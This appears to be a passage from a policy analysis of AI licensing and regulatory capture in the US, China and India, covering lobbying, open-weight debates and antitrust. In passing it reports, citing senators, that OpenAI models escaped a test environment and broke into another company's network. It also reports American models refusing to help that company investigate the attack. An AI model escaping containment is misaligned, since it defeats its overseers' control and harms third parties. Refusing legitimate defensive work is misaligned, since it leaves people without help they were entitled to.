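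Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had called the June 2 order a de facto licensing regime as soon as Trump signed it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get licensed, including the officials in charge. (Ball has since announced a move to OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.)

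The White House rejects the description. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the June order bars mandatory licensing. But the order says only that its section on testing doesn't authorize a mandatory license. Other clauses preserve departments' existing powers and prevent companies from using the order to sue the government. The disclaimer therefore gives developers little protection, and the Commerce Department could require an export license ten days later without violating the order.

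Anthropic needed a license to serve foreign users between June 12 and June 30, and in practice to serve American users too. OpenAI's case is less clear. It could legally have released GPT-5.6, and one of Axios' sources said the company had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic. It might have accepted some delay without any threat.

Defenders of early federal involvement mostly defend its aim rather than its method. In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim argued that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that affect national security, but called the government's improvisation "extremely sub-optimal." A Lawfare commentary puts more of the blame on Anthropic, saying that the company dismissed the government's concerns and citing an official who said it had declined to delay its release.

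Even critics of the process see a need for some control. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five senators called the administration's approach ad hoc and unpredictable. But they wrote that the government could not be passive after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into another company's network. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

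In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball compares the episode with drug regulation. The FDA can reject a drug only for reasons listed in law, and it must explain its decision in writing and allow appeals. Judging the danger of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) is a similarly technical task. Ball thinks White House officials attempted it in a few days, without much technical knowledge and with a grudge against the company. Several of the bills in Congress would replace this arrangement with written rules.

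### Capture or favoritism

In June, the government held back releases by two of the leading AI companies, and both objected. No newcomer is known to have had a release held back. Stigler's theory, by contrast, predicts that leading companies will seek controls that keep newcomers out.

Companies influenced events in other ways. The lobbying in May appears to have weakened the order, which resembles corrosive capture, though a 30-day review could also be better than a 90-day one. According to Lawfare, the action against Anthropic began when Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, raised concerns with the government. Amazon competes with Anthropic, so a follower of Stigler might suspect that it wanted the government to remove a rival's product. But Amazon also rents computing to Anthropic and gains when Anthropic's models sell well, and an executive who had learned of a real danger would probably have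 raised concerns too.

Critics most fear favoritism by officials, which fits the tollbooth view better. The Center for American Progress imagines a president approving a model from a company in which his family has invested while delaying a competitor's. It also imagines one party's campaign getting early access to a model before an election while the other party's doesn't. It says secrecy would make both possible, but doesn't allege that either has happened.

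Some of the facts make favoritism plausible. When the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic, it was already in a legal fight with the company, which the Defense Department had tried to label a supply-chain risk. It only asked OpenAI to limit a launch. Anthropic also claimed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could find the same software flaws. But the different treatment may have had an innocent cause. Fable was already in public use when the concern arose, so officials could no longer ask for a limited launch. They also restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later.

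The tollbooth view also requires that officials get something in return for approval, and there is no public evidence that either company paid money or did a political favor for its clearance. OpenAI reportedly changed a great deal during the talks, but an honest regulator would also have asked for those changes if they made GPT-5.6 safer. To tell a toll from a safety requirement, an investigator would need to know what officials demanded and whether they demanded the same of every developer with a similar model.

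Members of Congress have asked for this information. In a June letter released by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), a bipartisan group of House members asked what principled distinctions the Commerce Department was drawing between models. The five senators asked how the government would treat developers with comparable models consistently, how a company could appeal, and how officials recorded the changes they requested.

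Case-by-case decisions can be wasteful even if officials are honest. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington, a mild version of the moves to the capital that Krueger described. Their presence may have made the testing better and faster, but a small developer would find it harder to spare experts for two weeks.

Two cases in four weeks can't show whether favoritism or inexperience was the cause. An administration with no agreed procedure, facing a new kind of risk, might have acted much the same toward a company it liked. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile, and the government did reverse itself within three weeks. For the debate over licensing, the episode is also poor evidence that a permanent agency with published standards and court review would play favorites or, despite OpenAI's 13 days,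 that it would be quick.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

The American controls are almost the reverse of an ordinary entry barrier, because they apply to the leading companies and exempt most of those trying to catch up. Axios reports that the August framework excludes open models and that many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it. A challenger could therefore release its models without facing these controls until it reached the frontier.

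At that point the review could matter a great deal. If a model earns its money over seven months and the review delays it by one, the loss is equivalent to a 17 percent rise in the entry cost in the earlier calculation. That gives a little less than an even chance of losing one developer in five. The calculation probably overstates the effect, because a company can do its own final testing during the review. A challenger might also find it hard to plan, because the threshold is classified and officials share it only "as appropriate."

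Smaller developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that some people expect the exemption to help companies catch up because they will face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

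The senators' letter gives two pieces of evidence that Chinese developers gained. One Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic disabled its models, and the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused to help. But share prices rise for many reasons, and the refusals came from the American developers' own safeguards, which the senators suspect had become too strict under government pressure. The letter gives no figures on customers who switched, which would be better evidence.

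Exempting open models is hard to justify on safety grounds if they are as capable as the closed models under review. One practical reason for the exemption might be that the most capable open models are mostly Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme has no influence over their developers.

### China's registration system

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in China and exempt models that a company uses only internally or for research. The provider of any service that could influence public opinion, a category that includes nearly every chatbot, must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The official term is closer to "filing" than "licensing," but in practice the filing works as a license, because a provider generally can't launch until the regulator accepts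 it.

An official technical standard from February 2024 sets out much of what an applicant must prove. It lists 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of state power to copyright infringement. The applicant must assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. This last limit is an unusual safeguard against models that pass safety tests by refusing so much that they are useless.

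The system has not kept the number of providers small. The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. The first group, in August 2023, included large companies such as Baidu and young ones such as MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. An application built on a model that has already passed needs only a simpler registration with local authorities. This makes it easier to enter the market for applications, but it also steers developers toward registered models.

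A list of successful applicants can't be used to count the companies that gave up or never applied. China's rules took effect nationwide on the same day, so researchers can't compare regions with and without them, and economists do not appear to have measured their effect on entry. A study could compare public chatbots with AI services sold only to businesses, which mostly fall outside the rules. Even a favorable result would be weak evidence about an American safety license, because the Chinese tests mainly concern the content of a model's answers and were not designed to detect whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

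### India's two-week permission rule

In an advisory on March 1, 2024, India's technology ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. It didn't define either term, set a threshold or explain how officials would decide. Every language model makes mistakes, so the rule could have applied to all language models.

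A week earlier, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The timing suggests the ministry was at least partly worried about political embarrassment. Entrepreneurs and investors protested, and within days the minister said the advisory was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On March 15, the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement but still telling platforms to label unreliable models.

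The rule disappeared too quickly to have a measurable effect on entry. The protest succeeded even though many of the protesters ran small companies, the kind of scattered group that Stigler expected to have trouble organizing. It may have helped that the rule threatened all of them at once and that no established company was likely to gain from it.

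## Evidence on who shapes AI rules, and safeguards against capture

The entrepreneurs who defeated India's permission rule protested publicly. Companies usually try to influence AI rules less openly, so researchers have used interviews, news reports and disclosure forms to find out what these companies want and how they pursue it.

### Interviews and news reports

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The experts looked at a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. They named agenda-setting, such as persuading officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China,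 in 15 interviews. They named lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and companies' control of information in nine.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using that influence against competitors, and two of them doubted this applied to AI. One said developers weren't seeking protection because they had not yet turned their models into a successful business. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost billions of dollars. The second reason is consistent with the earlier calculations for audits and safety plans, but the first is out of date because the leading developers now have large revenues to protect.

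Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They also named 14 goals that regulation should serve, which makes capture hard to diagnose. Someone who mainly wants innovation and someone who mainly wants safety could disagree about whether a weak law had harmed the public.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms, from bribery to hyping technologies, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search covering three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each around an international AI summit.

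The results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories, and officials' moves between government and industry appeared in 24 percent of the forum articles and 5 percent of the Reuters stories. The mechanisms were also hard to label. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then agreed on final labels by discussion.

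Many of the instances involved companies ignoring copyright, privacy or other laws, or interpreting them in disputed ways. Breaking a law isn't capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense unless the company also gets officials to change the law or stop enforcing it. Birhane and colleagues say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or whether any of these mechanisms changed a rule. The most common arguments reported in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is needless red tape (15). None of the 11 recurring arguments was for stricter rules, but the search ended before Anthropic began asking for the government to be able to block releases.

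Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety rules are especially open to capture and could entrench the leading companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites his reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who don't understand a technology have to learn about it from the companies they regulate, which is a good reason to expect capture, but the capture could take different forms. A regulator that depended on developers for information might write their current practices into law, which would burden newcomers, or it might approve a dangerous AI system, as the FAA approved the 737 MAX.

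Groups outside the AI industry may also pose a greater risk of capture than AI companies do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, while a central AI regulator would face pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups whose incomes AI threatens. If lawyers persuaded the regulator to keep AI out of legal work, the rule would protect incumbents outside the regulated industry, and a study of AI companies' lobbying would miss it.

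### Lobbying and campaign money

Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose 120 percent in 2023, with 85 percent of them hired by industry. Federal disclosure forms put OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying at about $3 million each in 2025, compared with about $26 million for Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects. The forms list the bills a company discussed but don't state whether it wanted them stronger or weaker. They show who had access to legislators, but can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of capture.

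Campaign spending is more revealing because the groups that spend it choose sides. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It wants a single national policy instead of separate state laws, and the first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. People at the leading developers are thus funding opposite sides, and the side that wants fewer rules started with much more money. It is harder to establish whether the money changed any votes in Congress.

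### Which rules companies supported

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. If the leading developers had wanted to keep out rivals, they should have welcomed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, supported it.

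| Dispute | Favored more regulation | Favored less |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Technology trade groups; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European arrangements to count instead |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Anthropic, which opposed the ban | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, who supported it |
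| Open-weight models (2026) | Anthropic, which wanted limits on copying but no ban on open models | Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and, later, Google and OpenAI |

Most of this record fits an effort to weaken rules better than an effort to raise barriers to entry. SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, so the opponents got much of what they wanted. But that doesn't prove corrosive capture, because SB 1047 may have been a bad bill. The governor objected that it covered models according to their size and cost and could give the public a false sense of security. People with no stake in the industry made the same objection.

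Companies also have a legitimate reason to want one federal law, since following 50 different state laws would be expensive, especially for a small company. But the proposed ten-year ban would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* quotes an article in which Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a national disclosure requirement. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025, despite the large companies' lobbying.

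Anthropic is the main exception to the pattern, but its positions haven't been consistent either. A leaked bill that it circulated in 2026 was weaker than the proposal in Amodei's essay and would have overridden some state laws. Wei and colleagues reported that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The leaked bill is one of the few cases in which outsiders can compare a developer's public proposal with what it asked legislators for.

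### The letter on open-weight models

On July 24, 2026, 25 companies and other organizations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models." The first signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. By August 2 the letter had 235 signers, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argues that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models of their own and that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous.

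Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's business predicts its position. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model, while free models could force Anthropic to lower its prices. But Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, still signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether such support was genuine. Signing was easy for the companies because the letter didn't require them to release anything.

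Three days after the letter, Anthropic published its own position, saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's output. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique and asks for narrow remedies where it is unlawful. A strict rule against distillation would benefit Anthropic by slowing the companies behind it, so this part of its position comes closest to raising a barrier to entry. The public might benefit too, because the rule would protect leading developers' incentive to pay for research that others can copy, and might slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

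### Sacks, Amodei and Gomez

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to get strict rules that only it could easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models as competitors. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange that followed in August 2026. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it has favored exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or cover only the most advanced models.

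The texts support Amodei on small companies. SB 53, for example, puts its main duties on developers with large revenues. But the compute threshold in his June essay would not exempt a challenger that had trained a frontier model and had no revenue yet. Sacks's charge also goes too far, because OpenAI and Google could comply as easily as Anthropic. His warning about long queues for approval is more convincing, since they could cost a developer far more than an audit.

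Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them closely, and he doesn't think regulation is the main reason a few companies dominate carmaking. But restaurants are a weak comparison for frontier AI developers, because they are cheap to open. Diners would also barely notice if one in a hundred closed, whereas losing one of five frontier developers could raise prices.

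Aidan Gomez, who heads Cohere, a smaller developer, has criticized safety standards set by the leading labs. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI called for American-led international technical standards on September 21, and that critics saw this partly as an attempt to entrench incumbents. In an earlier statement to the Senate, Gomez argued that incumbents are rarely the innovators and that regulatory capture usually puts larger burdens on newcomers. He recommended that public agencies buy more from new companies and disclose how their purchases support a variety of suppliers.

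A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues how such standards might exclude rivals. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. The danger is greatest if a standard prescribes the leading company's procedures. If the standard instead requires a result, such as resisting a particular kind of attack, a newcomer can look for a cheaper way to achieve it.

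Gomez also has a commercial interest in this argument. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*, Gomez (2026) told G7 leaders that they could have either sovereign AI or "digital serfdom." Gomez's company, Cohere, would benefit if governments looked for alternatives to the leading American companies.

### An antitrust exemption for safety

Competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that competition pushes developers to neglect safety and that the possibility of an antitrust case discourages them from cooperating. He lists several ways they could cooperate, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents to one another, sharing computing for safety research and agreeing to pause development if a model becomes too dangerous. Most of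 these would have little effect on prices or output, but a pause would restrict what customers can buy.

A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July 2026 would create a narrow antitrust exemption for developers that share information about threats, according to Mills. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an attempt to pass an exemption as part of larger legislation. AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

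Critics of the broad exemption include people who otherwise agree on little. The phrase in Law360's headline came from the Trump administration, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse." A lawsuit described in AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) alleges that the four companies have already coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce questions whether companies need an exemption, since existing law may already be able to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

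In the market example, suppose three firms agree to cut total output from 60 units to 40 and say that the cut is for safety. The price rises from 40 to 60, the firms gain 400 and customers lose 1,000, so the agreement is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 600 in harm. The firms would want it even if it prevented none, so someone other than the firms has to judge the danger.

*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a concern that a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power just as others are trying to catch up. A freeze on every company would preserve the leaders' advantage, but if only the leaders paused, their challengers would gain on them. Some supporters of a slowdown want governments to be involved. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international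 effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

### Gain, motive and the merits of a rule

Nearly everyone in these disputes would profit from the outcome they favor. Wei and colleagues note that accusations of capture can serve a company's interests. If a commercial interest were enough to discredit an argument, legislators would have to ignore Nvidia and Cohere as well as Anthropic.

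A rule can benefit both incumbents and the public. In the market example with careless firms, requiring the precaution reduces the number of firms from seven to five and more than doubles total welfare. Customers lose about 228 because the price rises, while each remaining firm makes a profit of about 28 instead of none. The five firms would benefit even if they had opposed the rule, but a researcher who looked only at profits and the number of competitors would wrongly conclude that they had captured the regulator.

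The R Street Institute applies the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists" to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. The name comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws removed their legal competition for the day. The theory explains how a sincere group and a self-interested one can together win a law that neither could win alone. The bootleggers' support does not show that Sunday closing was a bad law, because that depends on how the law affected drinking and crime.

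Motives are hard to establish even for people who know the companies well. Wei and colleagues heard that some companies genuinely want to protect the public, that some support regulation when it would hurt an unpopular rival, and that self-interested colleagues or allies may take over a sincere proposal. The best evidence comes from cases where a company's stated aim conflicts with its profits. Anthropic's support for exempting smaller rivals suggests sincerity, but its weaker draft bill suggests the opposite. A legislator can largely avoid judging motives by asking how a rule would treat an equally safe newcomer, and whether officials could enforce it against the company that proposed it.

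### Size exemptions, fixed terms and auctions

Legislators can also choose rules that are hard to exploit, whatever the companies' motives. Exempting small companies prevents a rule from keeping them out of the market, but it may discourage them from growing. French employers take on many more duties at 50 workers, and economists have found an unusually large number of firms with 49. A developer with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue probably wouldn't stop growing to avoid an audit, though it might delay a model to avoid a long review.

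Companies can also use exemptions to weaken the rules. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry attempts to widen the exemption for open models in the European Union's AI Act and to raise the Act's compute threshold. They gave the example of Cédric O, a former French official who became involved with Mistral, a start-up challenging established AI companies, and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

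A fixed term also guards against barriers, since a license or cap that proves useless will end unless someone renews it. But renewal can become routine. Many American states began periodic reviews of their licensing boards in the 1970s, yet the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Each renewal also gives the industry a chance to bargain for weaker rules.

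Fixed terms also weaken deterrence under the license-value condition. If a license in the market example has only five years left, it is worth about 1,137 instead of 3,000. A 10 percent chance of revocation then deters a holder from cutting corners only when the gain is below about 114, instead of 300. The government can restore some of the deterrent by renewing licenses only for holders with good safety records.

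Auctioning licenses reduces the reward for creating a barrier to entry because the public collects the rent. The United States gave away many cellular telephone licenses by lottery in the 1980s and received nearly 400,000 applications, many from people who had no intention of running a telephone company. One group of winners sold its Cape Cod license for $41 million. The government began auctioning such licenses in 1994, which ended the rush of speculative applications. But license holders would still oppose new licenses, and an auction wouldn't keep safety rules strong. The main proposals for frontier AI don't limit the number of licenses, so there would be no scarce licenses to auction.

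### Published reasons and court review

If officials publish their reasons, outsiders can check whether they treat similar companies alike. These checks can expose both kinds of capture and officials' own favoritism. The evidence that publishing reasons prevents capture is weaker. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency would be enough, and one thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings with officials would help only slightly.

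American agencies usually publish a draft rule, invite comments and explain their final decision, but this process doesn't give everyone equal influence. The political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules and found that agencies tended to make the changes businesses wanted, but not the changes other commenters wanted. Some of the businesses may have had better information, and the study can't show whether the changes hurt the public. Officials could make such influence easier to detect by stating which comments led to each change.

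Court review works best against arbitrary refusals and open protectionism. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Tennessee rule that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets, because it protected them from competition without serving a good public purpose. Two years later, another appeals court upheld a similar law in Oklahoma. Review therefore gives newcomers some protection, but the amount depends on what judges consider a legitimate reason for a restriction.

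Courts are less useful when officials are too lenient. A company that can't release its model has an obvious reason to sue, while people who might suffer in a future disaster may not be able to show that the approval has harmed them. Large companies can also use the courts to weaken rules. In 2011, business groups persuaded a federal court to strike down a rule that would have made it easier for shareholders to nominate corporate directors. The court found that the agency had not assessed the costs properly. That may have been true, but the case also shows why regulators might avoid strict rules that they would have to defend in court.

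### Evaluators, officials and public advocates

Having the government assign evaluators would mainly prevent capture that weakens rules. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that licensed private regulators compete to oversee AI companies, and warns that regulators who sell their services to developers might help the developers cheat. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that many competing regulators would be harder to capture than one government agency, but it doesn't model capture. Competition could make capture worse if developers choose the most lenient evaluator.

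The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues ran an experiment with 473 factories. For some factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Random assignment might also work less well for AI, because evaluators are scarcer than pollution auditors, and a judgment about a disaster that hasn't happened is harder to recheck than a smokestack reading. The July version of the FRONTIER Act leaves the choice of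 evaluator to the developer.

Limits on moving between an agency and the industry are also meant mainly to prevent weak enforcement. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them. But a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. Long bans on changing jobs might therefore remove a reason to work hard, and could also discourage people with scarce technical skills from joining the government. Wei and colleagues suggest better enforcement of existing ethics rules, AI training for the offices that apply them, and higher pay for regulators.

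Companies can influence officials in ways that employment rules don't cover. After the Deepwater Horizon oil platform exploded in 2010, investigators found that employees of the agency overseeing offshore drilling had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from oil companies (*Regulatory Capture*, 2026). The government abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones.

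A funded public advocate could oppose both kinds of capture by representing people who individually have too little at stake to hire lobbyists. Many American states pay advocates to represent customers when utilities ask to raise their rates. The economist Stephen Littlechild found that settlements involving Florida's advocate produced most of the state's utility rate reductions from 1976 to 2002. Some of those reductions might have happened anyway, but the utilities had to negotiate with a well-informed opponent.

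An advocate on AI would have a more complicated job than an advocate for utility customers, who mostly want lower bills. AI users may want new models quickly and cheaply, while other people may want more time for testing. An advocate for users would be more likely to notice a barrier to entry, and one for everyone else to notice weak enforcement. Congress would have to decide whether to fund one office for both groups or one for each.
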